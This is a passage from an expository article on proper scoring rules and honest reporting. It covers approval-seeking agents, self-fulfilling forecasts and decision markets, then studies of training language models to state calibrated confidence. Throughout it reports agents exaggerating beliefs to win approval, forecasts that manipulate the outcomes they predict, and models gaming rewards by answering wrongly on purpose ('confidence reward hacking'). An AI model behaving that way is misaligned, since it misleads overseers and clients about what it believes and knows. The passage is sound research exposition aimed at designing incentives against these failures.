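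A mixture of agents is harder to deal with, because no single bar suits them all. An agent that doesn't care about approval honestly reports a belief of 0.6, and a receiver with a bar of 0.7 refuses approval, even though approving would be worth 2 to the receiver. Training that made agents more honest could therefore make decisions worse until the receiver lowered the bar. The receiver could check reports against outcomes to detect exaggeration, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes, or about a hundred for 0.1.

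The model also assumes that the agent gets a score whatever the receiver decides. This is reasonable for rain, which the mayor can observe wherever he holds the ceremony. But if the receiver refuses an action, usually nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

Suppose refused requests score zero and the approval threshold is 0.7. An agent with a belief of 0.8 expects a score of −0.16 if approved, and approval itself is worth only 0.09 to it, so it would rather report a low probability and be refused. Only agents with beliefs above 0.9 seek approval. The receiver can correct this by giving refused requests a fixed score of −0.24, which is what an honest agent with a belief of 0.4 would expect. This restores the 0.7 threshold, but refused agents have no reason to report their exact beliefs.

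Even when the receiver makes every decision correctly, the reports may mislead other people. A report of 0.7 can come from any belief between 0.4 and 0.7. If these beliefs are accurate and equally common, the actions reported at 0.7 succeed only 55% of the time. Readers can't undo this distortion, as they could with a linear stake, because agents with different beliefs give the same report. Lovén and Tarkoma say this doesn't matter if the receiver uses the number only to decide whether to approve. It does matter if a clinician also reads it as a risk, an insurer uses it to set a premium, or someone averages it with other forecasts.

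Lovén and Tarkoma show that Boutilier's deduction, here a charge equal to the value of approval, would restore honesty. The receiver could then set the approval threshold at 0.4. The reports would be honest, but the decisions would improve only if approval is worth more than 0.36. However, an AI agent may have no money to pay the charge, and its training may have already fixed its rewards.

Developers could instead train the agent to care more about accuracy. In this example, the reserve report is 0.4 plus the square root of the value of approval, so reducing that value to a quarter of its size halves the largest exaggeration. These results all assume that the agent finds its best report exactly and makes only one request. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open how much the threat of losing future approval would restrain an agent that makes repeated requests.

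### What the scored-oversight theorem proves

Honest reporting is always optimal under a related theorem, but the theorem applies only to agents that care about nothing except their score. In *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, Lovén (2026) describes an agent whose private information is a single number M > 1, which indicates how much better informed the agent is than a public baseline. Each value of M corresponds to a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the agent reports a value of M. The receiver scores the report with a pseudospherical rule. These rules form a family with one parameter, k > 1, and k = 2 gives the spherical score.

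The theorem assumes that different values of M give different distributions, and that a certain average involving each distribution is finite, which keeps the expected scores finite. Under these assumptions, reporting the true M gives a strictly higher expected score than any other report, whatever the true M is. The receiver doesn't need to know which values of M are likely.

Lovén calls this part classical. Because the rule is strictly proper, the honest report has the highest expected score of all possible distributions, so it is still the best choice when the agent is limited to a smaller set that includes it.

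The new part concerns R, the ratio of a term that destabilises honest reporting to one that stabilises it, in a geometric model of one kind of misreport. When R is below 1, the stabilising term is larger. For outcomes with d = 2, 3 or 4 dimensions and k between d and d + 1, Lovén finds that R never exceeds 0.7324. The proof relies partly on numerical calculations that Lovén describes as semi-rigorous.

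With five dimensions, R stays below 1 for k up to 5.5718, but not for k of 5.5750 or more. With six or seven dimensions, the largest value of R was above 1 for every k Lovén tried. Honest reporting still gives the highest expected score in these cases, because the classical result holds in two or more dimensions.

Lovén explicitly excludes payoffs other than the score, so the theorem doesn't apply to the agent in the approval example. That agent believes the probability is 0.5 but reports 0.7 because it also wants permission to act.

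## What if the forecast changes the outcome?

When a forecast affects the event it is about, a strictly proper rule no longer makes honest reporting the best choice. The forecaster usually gains by adjusting her report to make the outcome easier to predict. The problem is harder when a client uses forecasts to choose between options, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out.

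Researchers call such forecasts performative, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions inflation forecasts, which change what people buy, and crime forecasts, which change where the police go.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports q, the probability of a run becomes

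f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

When the newspaper prints a report of 0.3, people are reassured and the probability falls to about 0.25, while a report of 0.7 alarms them and raises it to about 0.72. Only reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are still correct after publication. If f(q) is the probability after a report of q is printed, these are the fixed points of f, where f(q) = q. The forecaster's belief now depends on her report, so an honest report is one she still believes after allowing for its effect, which means it is a fixed point.

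Under the Brier score, the AI does best to report that a run is certain. That report makes the run 94.6% likely and gives an expected score of −0.054, compared with −0.09 for reporting 0.1 or 0.9 and −0.24 for reporting 0.6.

### Making the world more predictable

A milder example shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a report of q makes the event's probability 0.24 + 0.2q, so the only fixed point is 0.30. As in the first section, the expected Brier loss is the squared difference between the report and the event's probability, plus a term for how uncertain the event is, but the report now affects both terms.

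| Report q | Probability afterwards, f | Squared error, (q − f)² | Uncertainty, f(1 − f) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | −0.2073 |
| 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | −0.2180 |

The best report is about 0.233. It is wrong by 0.053, but it pushes the event's probability further from one half, and the gain in predictability is about twice the loss from the error.

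For any smooth rule, raising q slightly changes the expected score in two ways. It moves the report relative to the true probability, which adds to the score at the rate (f(q) − q)G″(q). It also changes the true probability at the rate f′(q), and each unit of probability is worth S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), which equals G′(q). Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the two effects cancel there, so

q − f(q) = f′(q)G′(q)/G″(q).

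This has the same form as the distortion from a stake in the previous section, with f′(q)G′(q) in place of λ, but the stake now comes from the scoring rule itself. Under the Brier score the right-hand side is f′(q)(q − ½), so self-fulfilling forecasts move away from one half. If a higher report makes the event less likely, f′ is negative and forecasts move toward one half.

### How general the problem is

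Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response f has that probability as its only fixed point, yet the forecaster does better by reporting something else. Suppose first that every forecast fulfils itself completely, so that f(q) = q. Every report is then honest, and the forecaster picks one where G is high. Now suppose the true probability shifts very slightly from the report towards a less profitable value, such as 0.3. Only 0.3 is still a fixed point, but the scores have barely changed, so the forecaster keeps her old report.

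These cases are also typical. For f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point. For a yes/no event, the formula above shows that an honest report can be optimal only if f′ or G′ is zero at the fixed point. Under the Brier score, this means that the forecast has no influence there or that the honest report is one half.

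The size of the error depends on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the best report under the Brier score differs from the resulting probability by at most L/2. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. The report can be further from the fixed point than from the resulting probability. When L is below 1, Oesterheld and colleagues limit the distance to the fixed point by dividing the corresponding limit above by 1 − L.

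Errors near these limits occur. Suppose that any change in the report changes the event's probability by half as much, and that the fixed point is 0.49. Under the Brier score, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0, which makes the true probability 0.245.

For forecasts with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best report under the quadratic score for 948 of them. The distance between the report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the same as moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The position of the fixed point predicted the error better than the strength of the response did. We can infer little from these toy responses about how wrong a forecast of inflation would be, but they show that large errors don't require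 a contrived f.

### A repair for two outcomes

If a client wants the error to be small, G′/G″ has to be small everywhere. For a yes/no event, G(q) = e^(Kq) with a large K achieves this, because the ratio is 1/K at every report and the error is f′(q)/K. In the example above, K = 20 gives a best report of 0.3125 and a true probability of 0.3025.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 20, the penalty for a given small error is about nine million times as large at a belief of 0.9 as at a belief of 0.1. If a client sets a penalty of $1 million for an error near 0.9, the penalty for the same error near 0.1 is about 11 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that guarantees such small errors has stakes that vary exponentially. They point out that an AI model trained with such a rule could be much worse at estimating probabilities in some parts of the range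 than in others.

The repaired rule also selects among fixed points. Since G is convex, its value is always greatest at either the lowest or the highest fixed point. In the bank example, G(q) = e^(20q) leads the AI to report about 0.95, and a run then has a probability of about 0.93. The mirror image, G(q) = e^(−20q), leads to a report of about 0.08 and a true probability of about 0.09. A client who knows which outcome is worse can therefore pick the version that favours the better one. G should slope downwards if the event is bad, as a bank run is, and upwards if it is good. The downward slope is also the condition that Shi, Conitzer and Guo found for forecasters who can sabotage a project.

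With three or more outcomes, the repair fails because some error remains possible under any proper rule. When influence is weak, that error grows at least in proportion to L. The shape of G suggests why. With three outcomes, G is a bowl over a triangle, and keeping the error small in every direction requires its contour lines to bend very sharply. In a convex bowl, contours that bend this sharply are short, so they can't cover the whole triangle.

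*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, with an expected penalty that grows with the forecaster's misreport. If the penalty is (q − 0.3)² in the linear example, the best report under the Brier score moves from 0.233 to 0.275. Ten times the penalty moves it to 0.296, but no finite multiple makes it exactly 0.3, because the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from influencing the event is proportional to the size itself. Paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of a score, with the same audits, makes honesty optimal because she no longer gains anything from the outcome. However, the auditor must be able to determine what the honest report was, and Chan notes that it isn't clear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

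### Training that ends at a fixed point

A forecasting system may still end up at a fixed point if its training ignores the effect of its forecasts. The simplest such method is repeated retraining, where the developers fit the model to the outcomes that followed its last forecast. In the linear example, a model that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.34, then 0.308, then 0.302. In the bank example, any start below 0.6 leads towards 0.1 and any start above it towards 0.9. The starting point determines which of the two the model approaches, regardless of which is more profitable.

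Ordinary gradient training works similarly. The model makes a forecast, the outcome occurs, and the training algorithm adjusts the forecast in the direction that would have scored better for that outcome. On average the adjustment is proportional to (f(q) − q)G″(q), which is only the first of the two effects described above, and it is zero only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the process settles at a fixed point if it starts close enough and the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough.

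They prove a related result for learning over many rounds. They compare the model's total score with what someone would have earned by reporting, in each round, the true probability that the model's forecast had produced. Under mild conditions, the average shortfall goes to zero if and only if the model's average error does. Prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader is small, because no trader can then influence the event enough to profit from it.

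Other common methods restore the incentive to manipulate. A system that learns what score each report tends to bring, and then picks the highest-scoring one, learns to report 0.233 in the linear example. A developer who tries many training settings and keeps the one with the best total score unintentionally favors manipulation in the same way. Hudson adds that a model may have learned to search internally for high-scoring forecasts, and that a model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can affect the outcome.

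### Forecasts for each possible response

Some events have no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so every forecast is wrong.

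The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one for each policy response. She says many cases will follow if there is no distancing and few if there is. Both statements are correct whatever the policy makers then do.

Boeken and colleagues worked out when this helps. If we know only which variables affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast carries no further information about the outcome once we know the response. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and the response and outcome have no hidden common cause. It fails if people also stay at home of their own accord because the forecast frightens them. Hudson describes a similar problem, in which a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The forecaster can still influence what the professor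 orders. For example, if the forecaster predicts a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap.

Conditional forecasts create a new problem for the scoring rule. Suppose a company must choose between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. It will pick whichever project the forecaster rates more likely to succeed and pay her the Brier score for that project. If she is honest, the company picks A and she expects −0.25. If she says 20% for A and 25% for B, she expects −0.19, because the company picks B and never tests her false forecast for A.

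The example comes from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which proves that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem when the client always picks the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it does not take the client's preferences into account. The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the client acts on their prices.

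Boeken and colleagues extend the result beyond a client who picks the best option. For example, drivers may avoid a road when they hear that it will be jammed, so a forecaster who finds that road hard to predict can, by predicting a jam, send them to one that is easier to predict. If all we know is that the forecast affects the outcome only through some response, that response might favour hard-to-predict options after honest forecasts and easy ones after false forecasts. In that case, ordinary proper rules fail even for the option whose outcome everyone sees.

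### Choosing at random

One solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen. The company might pick the project that looks better with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability it had of picking that project. Her expected score is then the sum of her expected scores for A and B, whichever project the company prefers. This total is −0.4375 if she is honest, and saying 0.2 for A lowers it by 0.09.

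Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out scoring rules for clients who choose at random, and Chen et al. (2014) developed the approach further. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states that strict properness requires a decision rule that gives every action a positive probability. Committing to such a rule is hard when one of the actions would be a disaster. It can also be expensive, because if the company picks B one time in a hundred, it must pay 100 times the usual score when it does, and making B rarer raises the multiple.

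### Shares in the project

A client can avoid randomness by rewarding the forecaster for good results. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. They proved that a rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the expert a strict reason to reveal only which action is best and the client's expected gain from it. If the rule also rewards accuracy about anything else, such as the spread of possible outcomes, the expert will recommend actions that score well on that measure. Suppose the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another is certain to lead to the worst one. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the first action and 1 for the second.

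The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. For example, each share might pay $1 for every $1 million of profit, with a price that rises steadily from zero, so that the price after x shares is x dollars. An expert who expects a profit of $3 million buys three shares, since any further share would cost more than it is worth. The number of shares bought reveals the expected profit, and the expert earns $4.50 on average. An expert who recommended an action with an expected profit of $2 million would buy two shares and earn only $2 on average, so recommending the better action pays more. McCarthy's weatherman, who buys the client's business, is an early version of this idea.

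With several experts, the client must not let any of them sell shares short, because an expert who did would gain if the project went badly. The scheme also requires the client to assign a number to every outcome, which is harder for a government than for a firm.

Boeken and colleagues show how to get honest probabilities as well, if the client knows that the options differ in expected value by more than some amount Δ. The client pays the forecaster the value of the result plus Δ times a proper score that runs from 0 to 1. In the example of projects A and B, suppose success is worth 1, so that the expected values differ by 0.25, and let Δ be 0.2. An honest forecaster expects a payment of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If she steers the company to B, she expects about 0.41. The accuracy bonus is too small to make the worse project attractive, but she still maximizes her expected payment only by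 reporting the better project's probability honestly. If the two options were nearly equal in expected value, the bonus would have to be tiny.

Their second remedy removes the reward for predictability directly. The client pays according to an estimate of the Bregman divergence between the report and the probability that the report produced, so only the squared error in the earlier table counts. This requires at least two outcomes for each response under the same forecast. If the event happens in a share s of n independent cases, the Brier version of the penalty is

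(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck, and the expected penalty is (f(q) − q)². In the linear example, this is 0 for a report of 0.300 and 0.0028 for a report of 0.233. The method does not work for a one-off event. It also gives the forecaster no reason to guide a client to the better option when the client is choosing between several. In the example with A and B, lying about A has an expected penalty of zero, the same as reporting honestly.

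### Rival forecasters with opposite scores

Hudson applies the zero-sum payment from the section on collusion to whichever option the client takes. Each forecaster's payment is her own score minus the average of her rivals' scores. If the client moves to a more predictable option, everyone's score improves equally, so nobody gains.

Suppose Dana and Eli both know the true chances for projects A and B, and the true chance for A is 0.5. For each project, the company believes the more favourable of their two forecasts, and it then picks the project that looks better. If Dana says 0.2 for A and Eli says 0.5, the company picks A and Dana expects to lose 0.09 to Eli. If both say 0.2, the company picks B and neither gains, but either of them could expect to win 0.09 from the other by saying 0.5 and getting A chosen. If Dana instead overstates B to get it chosen, she expects to lose to Eli, who forecasts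 B honestly.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no forecaster would change alone), the client takes the best option and all forecasts for it are honest. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. Forecasts for the rejected options can still be wrong. A client who wants honest forecasts for those too can choose at random among the options they would be willing to take, without risking a disastrous one.

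Hudson tested the idea on small models that forecast the results of eight possible actions. The training method deliberately let the models learn from their influence on the client's choice. Models trained on their own scores became better at predicting the results of whichever action the client took. Their forecasts across all eight actions improved at first but then got worse, and the client's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum scores, overall accuracy and the client's benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

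The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by lying. Suppose Dana has learned that B's chance of success is really 0.45, while Eli still believes 0.25. If both are honest, the company picks A and Dana gains nothing. If she says 0.51 for B, the company picks B, the worse project, and she expects to win about 0.036 because she knows more about B than Eli does. Hudson leaves this case to future work. In one version of the experiments, the two competing forecasts came from randomly altered copies of the same model. They disagreed somewhat, and no such dishonesty appeared, but two experts with different sources could disagree far more.

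*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) applies joint scoring to the question of which outcomes a forecast should distinguish. In its example, a company values new software at 10 if it exceeds its target, 9 if it meets it, 5 after a minor failure and 0 after a major one. If a forecast groups outcomes together, the company assumes that outcomes in the same group are equally likely.

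| Outcomes in the forecast | Value of old software | Value of new software | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Keep old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Keep old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | Deploy new |

The simplest list that allows the right decision here has three outcomes. Hudson and colleagues proved that no payment can reliably lead a single forecaster to choose the simplest sufficient list, because the client can't tell a harmless simplification from one that hides something important. With two forecasters, the first proposes a list and the second may split its entries further. The first earns more for a simpler list but pays a large penalty if the second finds a split that changes the decision. In equilibrium, the first gives the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and the second doesn't split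 it.

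## Do language models trained with proper scoring rules state honest confidence?

Language models trained with a proper scoring rule state much better calibrated confidence on the kinds of questions they were trained on, but they are still overconfident on unfamiliar ones. It is harder to say whether the stated confidence reflects a belief, because this training can produce calibrated numbers in a system that has nothing resembling a belief.

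In this setting, a model answers a question and then states its confidence, a probability that the answer is right. This confidence is the report q, and the event is that the answer is right. Unlike a weather forecaster, the model can influence the event it forecasts, and under some reward schemes it can earn a higher reward by choosing a worse answer.

### Why guessing pays

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, and the training algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to guess. This reward doesn't train the model to state honest confidence either, because the reward is the same whatever number it gives.

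*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that tests measuring only accuracy reward guessing in the same way, which leads to "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

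Kalai and colleagues consider a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 75% sure.

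The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a similar quiz with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these two figures implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, so it guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

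That does not make Fable's guesses a mistake under this scoring. It was right on about 87% of the questions it attempted, and answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score −29, and declining every question would be better. The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of knowledge, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%.

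### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model when to decline, but only for one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train the model to state a number. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives each response the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q².

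If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Whichever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right.

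These rewards come from the curve G(p) = p², the textbook version of the Brier score introduced earlier. It differs from p² − p only by the linear term p. That term made no difference when the forecaster could not affect the event, but here it determines which answer earns the highest reward. The table shows the expected reward for stating an honest confidence under four schemes.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
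|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The first row describes a deliberately wrong answer, such as gibberish, with a stated confidence of 0. Under the Brier score alone, this gets the best possible score, which an honest attempt can match only if the model is certain of being right. When the log score is added to the correctness reward, the deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

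A larger reward for correctness can't fully fix the log score. If a right answer earns a bonus of λ, the slope of G is λ + ln(p/(1 − p)), which for any λ is negative when p is close enough to 0. Damani and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper rule, some finite bonus is enough. For the Brier score, the smallest such bonus is 1.

They also tested the log score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could instead give the invalid answer −1 with confidence 0. With the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

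In one sense, the model that always answers −1 is perfectly honest, because it states zero confidence in an answer that has no chance of being right. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence, so the developer has to reward good answers separately.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. During training, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

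The table compares the results by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the frequency of right answers. The last two columns are averages over six kinds of question that were not in the training data, including mathematics and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
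| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR had almost the same accuracy as correctness-only training and a much lower calibration error. When the training was on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness alone, again at nearly equal accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, though, the error with RLCR was still large, with stated confidence differing from the frequency of right answers by an average of 21 percentage points.

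A model that was right 62% of the time on HotpotQA and always stated 0.62 would be perfectly calibrated, like Ana, who always forecast the base rate. Its Brier loss would be about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training and 0.21 for RLCR. The model could therefore have achieved most of RLCR's improvement over correctness-only training by learning only its average success rate.

The RLCR model learned more than its average accuracy. It used the whole range of confidences, whereas the model trained only for correctness nearly always stated 0.9 or more. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the RLCR model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The correctness-only model scored 50% on the same measure, which is no better than chance.

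The reward seems to matter more for calibration than the instruction to analyze uncertainty. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an uncertainty analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

Results on other models are less impressive. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reran RLCR on mathematics and found that it lowered accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.22, but accuracy also fell, from 56.9% to 54.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, calibration error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. The proof shows that the best possible policy involves no trade-off, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

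Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in the reasoning that led to its answer. It penalises the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the square of the second confidence when the answer is wrong. In their main comparison, this lowered the calibration error further than RLCR did and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 0.8 chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.69 in that answer. The models start out overconfident, so the improvement may partly come from the penalties pushing their stated confidence down.

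### When a wrong answer pays

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly on purpose to make one's confidence easier to get right. They describe a reward scheme as a pair of functions, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and require three things of it:

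- higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers the reward for a wrong one;
- the true probability is the best confidence to state;
- the expected reward for an honest confidence rises with the chance that the answer is right.

The first two requirements amount to properness, and the third requires the curve G to slope upwards. Its slope is f(q) − g(q), which never falls as q rises, so it is enough to check that a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. This mirrors the condition that Shi, Conitzer and Guo found for forecasters who can bring about a bad event.

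Earlier we split a proper score into the losses of people with different decision thresholds. Tan and colleagues show that these schemes split similarly into versions of Kalai and colleagues' quiz, one for each threshold t, where the model counts as answering if its stated confidence is above t. If the version with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the rewards add up to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Every scheme that meets weak versions of the three conditions is a weighted sum of this kind, apart from a constant added to each of the two rewards.

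They tested the theory on several small models. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked relevant source texts, and on the easiest group of problems from DeepMath, a mathematics set.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
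| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by less than a sixth on easy ones. This fits the earlier table, where a deliberate failure scores better than an honest attempt only if the chance of being right is below one half. Some of the models gave answers such as "Unknown" with confidence 0. Gains elsewhere during training could hide this from a developer who looked only at overall accuracy.

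The last row shows that the log score can be safe in practice if its weight is small enough. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the slope of G is negative only for probabilities below 1/203. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping stated confidences above that value.

The theory does not predict when hacking will happen. On another mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the Brier weight barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues likewise saw no collapse with the log score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. A model may not fail deliberately often enough for training to reinforce it. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good accuracy either. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores satisfied all of them but reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems.

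### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to stop the score from influencing the answer. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, not to its reasoning or answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08. When they applied the same reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero.

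*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state its confidence without using reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The model then completes the phrase "Confidence:" with a number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner takes the probability the model assigns to each of these 101 numbers, calculates the Brier loss each number would receive, and averages the losses, weighted by those probabilities. Training adjusts the model to reduce this average.

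The average loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number with the lowest expected loss, which is the one closest to the true chance that the answer is right. The incentive is therefore proper up to rounding. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has to try one number at a time and observe the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that when the right labels are known, training directly on a proper score has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise.

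ConfTuner's results varied widely between models. On HotpotQA, it lowered the calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over five sets of questions, four of them unfamiliar, the errors after training were 0.11 for Llama, 0.19 for Ministral and 0.29 for Qwen. These figures cannot be compared directly with RLCR's because the starting models and the tests were different.

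### How a training algorithm can undo a proper rule

A strictly proper reward can still produce extreme overconfidence if the training algorithm changes the reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method that samples a group of responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

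Suppose an experiment has a 0.8 chance of success and the model's sampled forecasts are all close to 0.8. Under the log score, raising a forecast by 0.01 increases the score by about 0.0125 if the experiment succeeds and lowers it by about 0.05 if it fails. Success is four times as likely as failure, so the two effects balance on average and the forecast should stay where it is.

But the rewards in the group are about four times as spread out after a failure as after a success, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Since success is still four times as likely, training pushes the forecast up, even at 0.9 and 0.95. The linear score in the first section creates the same incentive. This happens with any smooth proper rule when the sampled forecasts are close together, because the division removes the difference in size between the gain and the loss,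 which made the rule proper.

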